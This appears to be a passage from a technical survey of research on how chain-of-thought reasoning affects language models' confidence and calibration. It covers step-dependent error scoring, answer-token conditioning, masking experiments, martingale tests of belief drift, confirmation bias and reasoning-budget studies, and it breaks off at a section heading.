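In their example, A has a probability of 0.9 if B is true and 0.5 if it is not, and each further judgment supports the one before it in the same way. Someone who is certain of B gives A a probability of 0.9. If they give B a probability of only 0.9, A falls to 0.86. If they are also only 0.9 sure of the judgment that supports B, A falls to 0.844. Each further doubt lowers the probability of A by less, and it never falls below 5/6.

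The product rule for reasoning chains needs the same correction, because an answer can be right even when a step is wrong. The 0.67 for twenty steps is the probability that every step is right. On a yes-or-no question, if chains with a wrong step still give the right answer half the time, the probability of a right answer is 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.5 = 0.83.

### Scoring dependent steps together

Software that estimates the reliability of a chain often scores each step separately, so a step that follows correctly from a mistake can receive a high score. *Probabilistic Chain-of-Thought* (Saravanakumar, Wesenie and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a hidden Markov model, which treats each step as right or wrong and makes this unobserved state depend on the state of the step before. The method uses the confidence scores of all the steps to calculate the probability that each one is right, and an early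 error lowers this probability for every later step. On two sets of mathematics problems, the method reduced the expected calibration error by 76% compared with the best simpler rule. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (Kim, Falet and colleagues, 2026) also gives each step a hidden variable for whether it is correct, and searches over combinations of their values.

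*Recurrent Confidence Chain* (Mao and Venkat, 2026) carries uncertainty from step to step with a running average, giving each new step's confidence a fixed weight and the previous average the rest. With the model Qwen3-8B on Chinese college-entrance mathematics, this method had a calibration error of 3.6%, compared with 10.1% for the best competing method and 19.0% for the probability of the final answer's tokens. On causal questions with another model, one competing method did slightly better.

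In a running average, however, early doubts matter less as more steps are added. If the first step has a confidence of 0.3, the next ten have 0.9 and each new step counts for 40% of the average, the average rises to 0.90. That may be appropriate if the first step was a mistake that later steps corrected. But if the conclusion depends on the first step, the probability that the argument is sound can't be higher than 0.3.

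A hidden Markov model has a related limitation, because it links each step to the one just before it. Step 4 of the seats example starts again from the question, so it should not inherit an error from step 3. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) allows for this with a method called ARES. A language model estimates the probability that a claim follows from a set of premises. ARES keeps the claim as a premise with that probability, judges the next claim using only the premises it has kept, and averages over many runs.

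For example, one claim may follow from the question with probability 0.9, and the next may have probability 1 if the first is kept and 0.1 if it is not. The second claim's score is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, the same kind of sum as in the reply to Hume. A judge that took all the earlier text for granted would give it a score of 1.

You et al. tested this on artificial proofs from which they had removed a rule. In one, a step used the missing rule to derive a symbol, and the next step correctly applied an existing rule to that symbol. A judge that accepted all the earlier text gave this later step a score of 1, while ARES gave it 0. On proofs of up to 50 steps, ARES scored at least 89% on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. Other methods fell to between 30% and 40%.

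ARES's advantage was much smaller on more natural chains. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, ARES scored 0.71 on one collection, compared with 0.70 for judging each step on all the text before it. You et al. attribute this to errors spreading less in such chains and to labelers not always marking inherited errors. In another test, a program had to choose between a correct chain and a corrupted version of it. Using only the final step's score, it chose correctly 66% of the time with ARES and 24% with the simpler method. Using the average score of all the steps, it chose correctly 73% of the time with ARES and 79% with the simpler method.

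ARES can also overcount restatements. Suppose the judge gives a claim a 0.9 probability of following from the question, and the chain then repeats the claim in other words. In the 90% of runs that keep the claim, the repetition scores 1. In the other 10%, the judge assesses the repetition from the question and again gives it 0.9, so its average score is 0.99. A third statement of the claim would score 0.999. But any doubt about whether the claim follows applies equally to its repetitions. Making one decision for all three statements would keep the score at 0.9, but the program would first have to detect that they make the same claim.

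## How confidence moves as a model reads its own reasoning

A model can read its whole reasoning chain when it writes its final answer. If the chain only restates a conclusion, or reports a re-check that was very unlikely to fail, the model's confidence should barely change. In experiments it often rises, sometimes almost to certainty. This looks like counting the same evidence twice, but a model may also give an answer a high probability simply because it has just written it.

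### Confidence in an answer already written

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) measured the rise in confidence in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In one example, the correct answer was 2 inches, but the model answered 3 both with and without a reasoning chain. When it reasoned, the probability it gave to 3 climbed steeply as the text settled on that answer, and ended higher than when it answered directly.

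They call the mechanism *implicit answer conditioning*: once the chain has argued for 3 inches, "3" is the natural way to continue it. The effect of the chain on confidence is the difference

P(answer | question, chain) − P(answer | question)

where both terms concern the answer that the model finally gave. If the chain had gathered good evidence, the difference should be larger for right answers than for wrong ones. On MathVista, a collection of mathematical questions about pictures, it grew at nearly the same rate for both.

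Confidence that rises equally for right and wrong answers does not help anyone tell them apart. Welch and colleagues score how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one and 0 means random order. On MathVista, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.43 when it answered directly and 0.22 when it reasoned first, even though reasoning raised its accuracy from 64% to 70%. A version of the model trained to reason at length reached 80% accuracy but scored 0.01. Reasoning usually worsened calibration too, increasing the expected calibration error of the answer-token probability in 13 of 16 comparisons across four models and four sets of questions. For InternVL3-9B on MathVista, the error rose from 0.05 to 0.20 while accuracy hardly changed, so the increase must have come mainly from a change in confidence.

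The length of the chains doesn't explain the rise. Confidence was lower after longer chains, even when the researchers controlled for whether the answer was correct, probably because models write more about questions that are hard for them. Confidence was higher when the model had named its final answer more times in the chain. This held across the models and sets of questions, and among wrong answers alone. The repetition may not cause the higher confidence, since a model that strongly favored an answer from the start might both name it more often and be more confident in it.

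The study also asked the models whether their answers were right and treated the probability of "yes" as a kind of stated confidence. That probability had almost no correlation with the number of mentions. But the prompt included only the question, the image and the answer, so the models could not see the mentions in the original chain. The result is therefore weak evidence about how stated confidence changes when a model can reread its own reasoning.

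### Hiding the answer

To test whether mentions of the final answer matter, Welch and colleagues took finished reasoning chains from Qwen3-VL-8B and replaced every exact occurrence of the answer with a placeholder. They then recalculated the probability of the same answer. As a control, they hid an equal number of randomly chosen tokens. The table shows how well the answer-token probability ranked right answers above wrong ones. OK-VQA asks general-knowledge questions about images, with answers of a word or two.

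| What the model had in view | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No chain | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Full chain | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Chain with the answer hidden | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Chain with random tokens hidden | 0.21 | −0.03 |

On OK-VQA, hiding the answer in the chain restored nearly all of the ranking quality lost through reasoning, while hiding random tokens restored much less. The final answer was the same in every version of the chain, so this is good evidence that writing the answer in the chain inflates its probability.

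On MathVista, hiding the answer recovered only about a fifth of the loss. A mathematical chain can reveal its result without stating it. For example, "408 − 35 =" implies 373 even if that number appears nowhere else. Hiding numbers may also damage the calculation, which would explain why random hiding made matters worse.

The test is also limited as evidence about overcounting because it removes all mentions of the answer at once. It can show that the answer's presence matters, but not whether a sixth mention added anything after the fifth. The reported results also show how well the probabilities ranked the answers, not how far the probabilities fell.

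Another experiment came closer to repetition. Welch and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B reason about 200 MathVista questions and answer them, then asked it several times to reason further and answer again, with all the earlier text still in view. The probability the model gave its answer was clearly below one in the first round and close to one from the second round on. They conclude that the model became more committed without becoming more accurate, though they don't report accuracy for each round.

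Nearly all of the visible change came after a single round. Later rounds may have added more, but probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999 look the same on this scale, although they are almost seven bits of log-odds apart.

### How rarely a re-check changes the answer

Models that reason at length often reach an answer and then keep checking it. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined 3,427 chains from each of eight such models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another language model to mark each candidate answer in a chain. In over 90% of cases, consecutive candidates were both right or gave the same wrong answer. Changes from wrong to right usually made up less than 2% of cases. The text after the first candidate made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

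A low rate of correction doesn't prove that the checking is poor. If 80% of first answers are right, even a perfect checker can correct only the other 20%, and every check after that will confirm the answer. The share of wrong first answers that the model later corrects is a better measure. *FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the first complete solution in a chain with later ones, for five models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. It reported that only about 1% to 8% of wrong first solutions were replaced by a right one.

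Suppose all right answers and 95% of wrong ones survive a re-check. A successful re-check then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and raises the probability that an answer is right from 80% to 80.8%. The true ratio may be somewhat higher, because some solutions that stayed wrong may have changed to a different wrong answer, and that disagreement would be a warning sign.

Jiang and colleagues also found that later solutions turned a right answer into a wrong one more often than they corrected a wrong one, for every model and both sets of questions. This seems to contradict the small gain reported by Kang and colleagues. The results may differ because Kang and colleagues compared the first candidate answer with the final one, and a model can return to its first answer after a bad second attempt. In either case, the later text changes accuracy far less than its length would suggest.

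Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, studied re-checks that merely affirm what the model has already written. These re-checks tend to begin with words such as "Wait", and the model gives that first word a relatively low probability. Blocking "Wait" when its probability was low shortened reasoning chains by 8% to 19% across five models, with nearly the same accuracy.

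### Whether confidence moves when the answer does not

A model could keep the same answer through ten re-checks and still become more confident in it each time. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes by recording the probability of the correct answer after each step in a chain. They used a *logit lens*, a method that converts a model's internal state partway through its calculation into probabilities for the next token.

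The researchers looked closely at steps where this probability had already settled but the model kept writing. In 314 chains with 1,704 such steps, the model's committed answer never changed during any of them, and 90.1% of the steps moved the probability by less than 0.001. This result is partly built into the selection, because the researchers classified steps as settled when the probability barely moved. That weakens it as evidence against overcounting, even though a model that added up its own restatements would become more confident with each one.

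The threshold of 0.001 can also hide changes near certainty. A rise from 0.999 to 0.9999 is below the threshold, yet it multiplies the odds by ten. But at 0.85, the average probability for these steps, a change of 0.001 is negligible.

Li and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on the probability staying still. In 1,733 chains, they replaced one of these steps with text of the same length from another chain, then had the model give its answer. Accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points, which chance could easily explain. Replacing a nearby step or a random one lowered accuracy by about 2 points. The model evidently made little use of the content of the settled steps, at least in choosing its answer.

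They also cut chains short at a settled step and asked the model for an answer immediately. Accuracy was on average 2.8 points higher than when they cut one or two steps away. This advantage did not appear on MATH-500 or GPQA-Diamond, two sets of harder problems, where the model may still have been working out the answer.

If a re-check leaves the model's confidence unchanged, the model has not overcounted it. The re-check may have taken time and money, and a person reading the chain may still find it reassuring, but it has zero weight in the model's confidence. Zero is the correct weight for a re-check that would have passed whether or not the answer was right.

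Some re-checks do accompany real doubt. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. For DeepSeek-R1 on a general-knowledge test, the probe's confidence in the answer stayed at 90% or higher from the first step to the last in 215 of 522 chains. In those chains, the model reconsidered its reasoning in 1.5% of steps, compared with 3.3% in the others.

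Two of the paper's examples show the contrast. Asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the answer was over 90% before the chain began and stayed there. Asked for the output of a line of Python 3 code, R1 leaned towards an answer that was right for Python 2, noted at step 38 that the two versions differ, and changed its answer. The probe's prediction changed at about the same point.

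It is less clear whether doubt generally comes before the words that express it. For R1 on the general-knowledge test, reconsiderations were twice as common just after a shift in the probe's prediction. This pattern did not hold on harder science questions, and for OpenAI's GPT-OSS the order seemed to reverse. The results changed when the researchers altered how many steps they searched for a connection.

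Kang and colleagues found more repeated answers on easier problems. This need not conflict with the finding that models reconsider less often when they are sure, because Kang and colleagues counted every return to an answer, whereas Boppana and colleagues counted signs of doubt. A model that finds a question easy may well repeat its answer often and seldom question it.

### Changes of belief that one can predict

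The studies so far compare a model's confidence before and after particular steps. Another approach is to test whether its confidence changes in a pattern that no rational reasoner would show.

Take the earlier example of a re-check that catches half the errors of a model that is right 80% of the time. It passes in 90% of cases, which raises the probability to 8/9, and in the other 10% the answer is certainly wrong. Before the check, the expected later probability is

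0.9 × 8/9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.8

which is the probability the reasoner already had. This holds for any evidence or check, and statisticians call it the *martingale property*:

E[later belief − present belief | present belief = *p*] = 0, for every *p*

A person who expects to be more confident after thinking something over has a reason to be more confident now. Individual changes in confidence can be large in either direction, but nobody should be able to predict the average direction from the starting belief.

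He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test. For many questions, they fit a straight line

change in belief = *M* × starting belief + constant

and the slope *M* is the score. For a rational reasoner it should be zero apart from chance. A positive slope means that beliefs which start high tend to rise relative to beliefs which start low, so the model drifts further towards whatever it favored at the outset.

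They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference should accept a paper. Each model did each task under three kinds of instruction, and for ordinary chain reasoning the slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for paper decisions and 0.10 for opinions. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall.

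These slopes apply to a single step of reasoning. At a slope of 0.1, two beliefs that start ten percentage points apart are eleven points apart after one step, and would be 26 points apart after ten steps if the slope stayed the same. A reasoner that counted its own starting view as fresh evidence would go from 60% to 69%, and from 40% to 31%, which is a slope of about 0.9. The measured effect is much smaller than one full double count per step, but it could add up to a full double count over a long chain.

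The main weakness of the test is how it measures belief. He and colleagues had GPT-4o judge from the chains how strongly the text favored a claim. A model that writes cautiously at first and firmly at the end would get a positive score even if its internal probabilities never changed. Random errors by the judge are less of a worry because they tend to push the slope down. If GPT-4o puts a starting belief too high by mistake, the next reading will probably be lower.

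A positive slope also shows only that the earlier and later beliefs are inconsistent, and either could be wrong. For example, a model might start at 60% on claims of which 80% are true, and then move to 80%. Its changes would be predictable, but they would improve its calibration. On forecasting questions, the combinations with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores, which suggests that the drift did more harm than good there. The study did not show the same link for decisions about papers.

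### The first guess and the chain that follows

*Confirmation bias* is people's tendency to look for and interpret information in ways that support what they already believe. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for it in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Before letting each model reason about a multiple-choice question, they had it answer directly and recorded the probability it gave each option. They treated these probabilities as the model's initial leaning, and called the leaning strong if most of the probability fell on one option.

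On commonsense questions, Mistral-7B's reasoning chains were more likely to support its first choice when its initial leaning was strong. These chains were also shorter, with a larger share of the text explaining the favored option and a smaller share explaining why the others were wrong. When Mistral started out confident in a wrong answer, its final answer was seldom right but usually matched the one its chain supported, so most of these errors were already in the reasoning before the model chose an answer.

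A model's starting leaning also affected how it used another model's reasoning. Wan and colleagues gave OLMo2-7B reasoning chains written by Mistral that supported a different option from the one OLMo favored. OLMo adopted the chain's option in 78% of cases when its own leaning was weak, but in 50% when its leaning was strong. With the roles reversed, the figures for Mistral were 83% and 51%. Some of this resistance is rational, since a reader who is 95% sure needs stronger evidence to change sides than one who is 60% sure. The experiment does not establish how far the models should have moved.

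The study covers only one round of reasoning by fairly small models, which do not re-check their work at length as current models do. But it identifies one way the steps of a chain can depend on each other without repeating each other. If the pharmacist's model favours "safe" from the start, it may produce five different arguments for safety and none against. A reader who assumed the five came from an unbiased search would give them too much weight.

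### Three explanations

These results suggest three reasons why a model might be surer of an answer after reasoning.

- *Adding up*: the model treats each restatement or re-check as further evidence. This would be overcounting in the strict sense.
- *Reading off*: the text already contains the answer, or makes it obvious, and the probability reflects how well the answer continues that text.
- *Steering*: the model's first guess influences which steps it writes, so that the chain mostly contains support for that guess.

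Reading off best explains the findings on answer-token probability. It predicts that confidence will rise whether the answer is right or wrong, that hiding the answer will undo much of the damage, and that one round of answering will be enough to bring the probability close to one. An incidental result from Kang and colleagues also fits. When they cut chains off at a candidate answer and had the model finish from there, it gave a different final answer in fewer than 0.5% of cases. However, they had chosen chains in which the right answer came up more than six times, so a change was already unlikely.

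In an example from Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B had to find the smallest value of an expression. It made the main argument by writing out an inequality showing that the value is at least 16, but the measured probability of the correct answer was still 0.00. The probability jumped to 1.00 only at the next step, when the model wrote that the minimum was therefore 16.

*Reasoning or Fluency?* (Kim and Kim, 2026) offers some indirect support. Kim and Kim used the probabilities of all the tokens in a chain to pick the best of several chains. Shuffling the steps, or hiding earlier steps from the model while it scored later ones, generally changed the accuracy of the choice only modestly. These probabilities seem to depend more on how natural each sentence is than on whether the argument holds together. However, they cover the whole chain, not just the final answer.

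Reading off cannot explain all of the results. If models simply took the answer from the text in front of them, a strong leaning would not have led OLMo and Mistral to reject half of the chains they were given. Reading off also doesn't explain the results of the martingale test, which used a judge's reading of the text and no token probabilities. Steering is consistent with both findings, and with how rarely models correct themselves, because reasoning that mainly supports an existing leaning will seldom expose mistakes.

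None of these results requires a model to add up every mention of its answer as evidence, though several are compatible with it. A model that did this would be surer when there were more mentions, would approach certainty over repeated rounds and would get a positive martingale score, but each of these results has another explanation. Two findings also count against adding up. Many steps that restate a settled answer leave the internal probability almost unchanged, although the reservation about how the researchers selected those steps applies here too. And in the earlier experiments with messages in a prompt, models gave an exact repeat much less weight than a different message with the same answer. Adding up may still happen in some models, particularly the smaller ones that overcount copied reports.

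High stated confidence after a long chain is a weak sign that a model has counted the same evidence twice, because models can be overconfident without a chain. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) studied two models with 3 billion parameters that answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. Both were badly overconfident, though they had no chain to reread. Adjusting a small set of internal components while Qwen2.5-3B gave its rating reduced the model's expected calibration error on one set of questions from 0.49 to 0.11.

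The explanations can also work together. The first guess may steer the model toward a one-sided chain, the last line of the chain may then set the answer-token probability near one, and the model may also give the one-sided arguments too much weight. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If the probability only reflects the answer already stated in the chain, a better measure of confidence would help. If the model counts restatements as new evidence, it needs to learn to discount them. If the first guess steers the search, the search has to change.

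### An experiment to tell them apart

To settle the question, an experiment would need to vary only the number of restatements. It could use the problem from the previous section, in which a hall has 408 seats and 35 are broken. The experimenters would write the reasoning chains themselves. One version would give the calculation without the result. The others would also give the result, 373 usable seats, once, three times or ten times, and neutral text would keep all the versions the same length. With the chain still in view, the model would then give its answer and its confidence as a percentage.

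Because the experimenters write the whole chain, the first guess cannot influence it. To test steering, they would instead write only an opening guess, right or wrong, and let the model continue. Each explanation makes different predictions:

| Change | Adding up | Reading off | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the result once | Confidence rises | Answer-token probability jumps | No change |
| Restate it more often | Both measures keep rising | Little further rise, and none in stated confidence | No change |
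| Mention 373 without endorsing it | No change | Answer-token probability may rise | No change |
| Supply only an opening guess | No particular effect | No particular effect | The model writes more support for the guess |

The third row is needed because repeating text can make that text more probable even when the model doesn't treat it as evidence. Liu, Shen and colleagues excluded repetitive re-checks at the ends of chains from their counts because the model sometimes fell into a loop where each re-check made the opening word of the next more likely. If a sentence such as "a student guessed 373, but nobody checked" raises the answer-token probability as much as a real restatement does, the increase comes from repeating the number rather than from claiming that it is the answer.

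The results would also be easier to interpret if the model started near even odds on each question, so that its log-odds had room to move. It would also help if one version replaced the restatement with a new argument, such as the route through 25 rows. A restatement adds no support for 373, but a new argument adds some, so dividing the restatement's effect by the new argument's effect would show how much weight the model gives a repetition relative to a real argument.

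The masking test by Welch and colleagues already comes close to part of this design. It compares chains that contain every mention of the answer with chains that contain none. Leaving one mention visible, then two, then three, with the same chains and scoring method, would show whether the later mentions matter. Asking the model each time to state its confidence as a percentage, with the chain in view, would help to show whether any rise is more than the answer word becoming easier to predict.

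## Longer reasoning and confidence, the model's and the reader's

Many AI services let users or developers set how much a model reasons before it answers. If models count their own restatements as evidence, more reasoning should make them more overconfident, especially on questions where the extra text doesn't improve the answer. Some studies report this, while others report the opposite. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who decided how long the chains would be, what the studies measured as confidence and which answers they counted.

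### Raising the reasoning budget

Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change label many statements as low, medium, high or very high confidence. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, hid these labels on 300 statements and had models predict them. With the labels scored from 0 to 3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was 6% overconfident without reasoning and 21.3% overconfident with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. On a similar task, predicting how firmly experts regard substances as causes of cancer, its overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens.

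Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small budget, dropped to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget of 24,576 tokens. The early rise amounts to ten statements and could easily be chance.

"Overconfident" also has an unusual meaning here. A model that predicts "high" where the scientists wrote "medium" overstates how sure the scientists are, but it may have had little confidence in its own prediction. The result therefore doesn't show that reasoning made the model more confident in its answers. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) blurs this difference by citing the study, in a discussion of self-assessed confidence, as a case where accuracy fell while confidence stayed high. The bias would still matter to the pharmacist, who wants to know how well established a claim about two drugs is.

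Web search helped far more than reasoning did, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to information may be what limits accuracy. This would fit the principle that a chain cannot supply facts missing from both the prompt and the weights. However, each label appears right after its statement in the published reports, so a search could have found the label itself.

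Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, measured confidence more directly by asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini how sure they were of their own answers at low, medium and high levels of reasoning. Averaged over five sets of questions, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% between the lowest and highest levels, and the expected calibration error fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly and the calibration error rose by more, which would make sense if the models could produce more arguments but not the missing facts.

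Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, also report that reasoning can induce overconfidence, but their evidence is weak. They tested several budgets on only one model, Llama 3.1 8B, using 47 trick questions, and could use only 42% of the responses they collected. Their figures are also inconsistent. With the most reasoning, they report an expected calibration error of 0.015, although the model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.245. The first number can never be smaller than the second, because

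|average confidence − accuracy| ≤ expected calibration error

On the left side, but not the right, overconfidence in one group of answers can cancel underconfidence in another. The gap between average confidence and accuracy was 0.49 without reasoning and half that with the most reasoning, as accuracy rose from 46% to 74%. If those figures are right, more reasoning made this model less overconfident.

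### Looking only at wrong answers

Mei and colleagues nevertheless conclude that models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning. Part of their evidence comes from questions that a model answered wrongly at every reasoning level, where the calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude.

Accuracy on such questions is zero by definition, so the calibration error equals the average stated confidence. This error can rise even in a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right with little reasoning and states 60% confidence for every answer. With more reasoning, it keeps those 60, gets ten more right, and states 70% for every answer. It is perfectly calibrated both times. But its confidence on the 30 questions it got wrong twice rose from 60% to 70%, so an experimenter who looked only at those would report that calibration had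 worsened by ten points.

In the same study, as models reasoned more, they gave more answers a confidence of 85% or higher, often without becoming more accurate on those answers. This is a better sign of a problem because it selects answers by their confidence, not by whether they were wrong, although it is somewhat at odds with the improvement in average calibration.

Confidence in wrong answers doesn't always rise, either. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared models' confidence before and after solving a problem. In a sample of 200 wrong answers, confidence was generally lower afterwards. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (released in 2026), was substantially worse calibrated after solving logic problems than before, and slightly worse after answering trivia questions.

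Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, avoided the selection problem. They gave seven models more than 15,000 questions on 57 subjects and had them answer each question once directly and once after reasoning in at least three steps. Reasoning raised the answer-token probability for all seven models, and raised it more for wrong answers than for right ones. Right answers already had higher probabilities, so they had less room to rise. Fu and colleagues also separately analysed the questions on which a model chose the same option both times. These include right and wrong answers, and accuracy on them is the same with and without reasoning, so any change in calibration must come from confidence.

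The table shows the expected calibration error for four of the models.

| Model | All questions, direct | All questions, reasoning | Same option, direct | Same option, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

On questions where the models chose the same option with and without reasoning, calibration error rose with reasoning for all seven models. Across all questions, it fell for the two OpenAI models, because reasoning also corrected some of their mistakes. Reasoning can therefore improve a model's overall calibration while inflating its confidence in the answers it would have given anyway.

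This was the answer-token probability, which Welch and colleagues found rises when the preceding text leads up to the answer. One of Fu and colleagues' examples doesn't fit that explanation neatly, because nothing in the chain argued for the answer the model gave. The model had to pick the option that is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Its chain wrongly described all four options as symptoms, but the model still gave the right answer, with a probability about ten points higher than when it had answered directly.

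### When the model decides how long to reason

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, studied how long models reasoned on science questions when no length was set. Accuracy and stated confidence were both lower for longer chains. Calibration hardly changed with length up to about 10,000 tokens. Beyond that it worsened modestly in the smaller models, but not in DeepSeek-R1, whose confidence fell more sharply as its chains grew.

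Models write more about hard questions, where lower confidence is justified, so a correlation between longer reasoning and lower confidence doesn't show that reasoning longer makes a model less confident.

A long chain can be a sign of a wrong answer, even compared with other chains for the same question. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, had a small reasoning model write 16 chains for each of 500 mathematics problems. On problems with both right and wrong chains, a randomly chosen right chain was shorter than a randomly chosen wrong one about 72% of the time for competition problems and 64% for grade-school problems. A model may therefore be right to lower its confidence when its chain is unusually long.

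Experimenters set the budget without regard to how well the model is doing, so a higher budget is not a warning sign of this kind. This may be why confidence often falls as reasoning gets longer when models choose the length, but can rise when experimenters allow more reasoning. The distinction isn't perfect, since a budget is usually a limit and a model may stop well before reaching it.

Some measures of confidence also depend on length for statistical reasons. Mallappa tested DeepConf, which records a model's confidence in each token, averages it over windows of 2,048 tokens and keeps the lowest average. These averages drift slowly up and down, so a longer chain has more chances to reach a low point. After Mallappa adjusted for length, the score was no better than chance at predicting whether a chain was correct. A study that relied on this score could report lower confidence in longer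 chains even if the models were equally confident in their answers.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared how well agreement between samples separates right answers from wrong ones when models have reasoning switched on and off. At 32 billion parameters, agreement ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 94% of the time with reasoning and 96% without it on one group of questions, and 83% and 89% on another. But the advantage of switching reasoning off appeared in only three of five data sets and was not clear in any single one.

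### What the extra text contains

The strongest evidence that reasoning can make models' stated confidence more accurate comes from Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They took six models trained to reason at length and compared each with an ordinary version of the same base model on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

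Those 36 comparisons are not independent, because three of the reasoning models share one ordinary counterpart. The figures for QwQ and Qwen3 in its reasoning mode are also identical throughout the study's tables, probably because of a copying error. Some individual differences are still large. On the trivia set TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and its ordinary counterpart had similar accuracy, at 73% and 72%, but the reasoning model's calibration error was 0.042, compared with 0.129 for its counterpart.

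Yoon and colleagues then tested which parts of a chain mattered. They took finished chains from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, removed one kind of content, and had the model state its answer and confidence again. GPT-4.1 made the more delicate edits. NonambigQA is another set of factual questions.

| What the model had in view | Calibration error, TriviaQA | Calibration error, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 0.042 | 0.195 |
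| Without the passage assessing its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.187 |
| Without phrases such as "maybe" or "I think" | 0.109 | 0.262 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.341 |
| No chain | 0.150 | 0.359 |

Accuracy barely changed between the four versions with a chain. When the edited chain kept only text that directly supported the final answer, the model was about as badly calibrated as with no chain. The model had no information that counterarguments had been removed, so its higher confidence wasn't necessarily irrational. But confidence could rise in the same way without any editing if a model's first guess leads it to write a one-sided chain.

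In one example, Yoon and colleagues measured a model's confidence at each point in a chain where its answer stayed "Cleisthenes", the Athenian reformer. Its confidence rose when it wrote that Cleisthenes had created a council of 500, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected him. These changes were sensible responses to reasons. Its confidence was highest after it wrote that it didn't think it was mixing up any details. That sentence adds no reason for the answer, so the last increase may be a small case of overcounting, though this is only one chain.

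Reading more text can raise or lower a model's confidence. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers repeatedly asked Qwen2.5-7B whether it could solve a mathematics problem while showing it more and more of its own solution. The model became more certain that it could solve some problems and more certain that it could not solve others. These results do not show that the added certainty was justified.

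Making a chain longer without adding useful content seems to do little for calibration. When Yoon and colleagues appended "Wait" to finished chains to make the models continue, calibration did not reliably improve. Mei and colleagues gave a model's chain to a fresh copy of the same model and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The average calibration error rose slightly with a neutral request but fell when they asked the copy to look for flaws. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception and became more overconfident.

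Some tasks give a model reasons for caution as it works. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to find every solution to a problem, such as every timetable without clashes, and compared the models' confidence with the share of solutions they had found. Models that wrote short chains were overconfident on the timetables, with calibration errors above 78%. With long chains, the error was below 10% for OpenAI's o4-mini but above 56% for the open models.

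Most of these comparisons are between differently trained models, for example GPT-4o mini and o4-mini, so chain length can't explain the whole difference. In a further test, the researchers interrupted long chains after different numbers of rounds of reflection. More rounds raised the share of solutions found and lowered confidence. Each new solution also proves that the earlier list was incomplete, which is a good reason for lower confidence that the new list is complete, and one that a question with a single answer doesn't provide.

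On hard factual questions, reasoning models can be worse calibrated than ordinary ones. Zeng and colleagues tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and the same ordinary counterpart on SimpleQA, where both got fewer than one answer in ten right. The reasoning model's calibration error was 0.70 and its counterpart's was 0.62, the reverse of the result on TriviaQA. Part of the gap arose because the ordinary model declined to answer far more often. Across SimpleQA and another factual test, it left 2,492 questions unanswered, while the reasoning model left 76. On questions that both answered, the errors were closer, at 0.64 for the reasoning model and 0.59 for the ordinary one. A reasoning model that rarely declines questions it can't answer would be a poor adviser for the pharmacist, even if its calibration on easier questions is excellent.

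### People who read longer explanations

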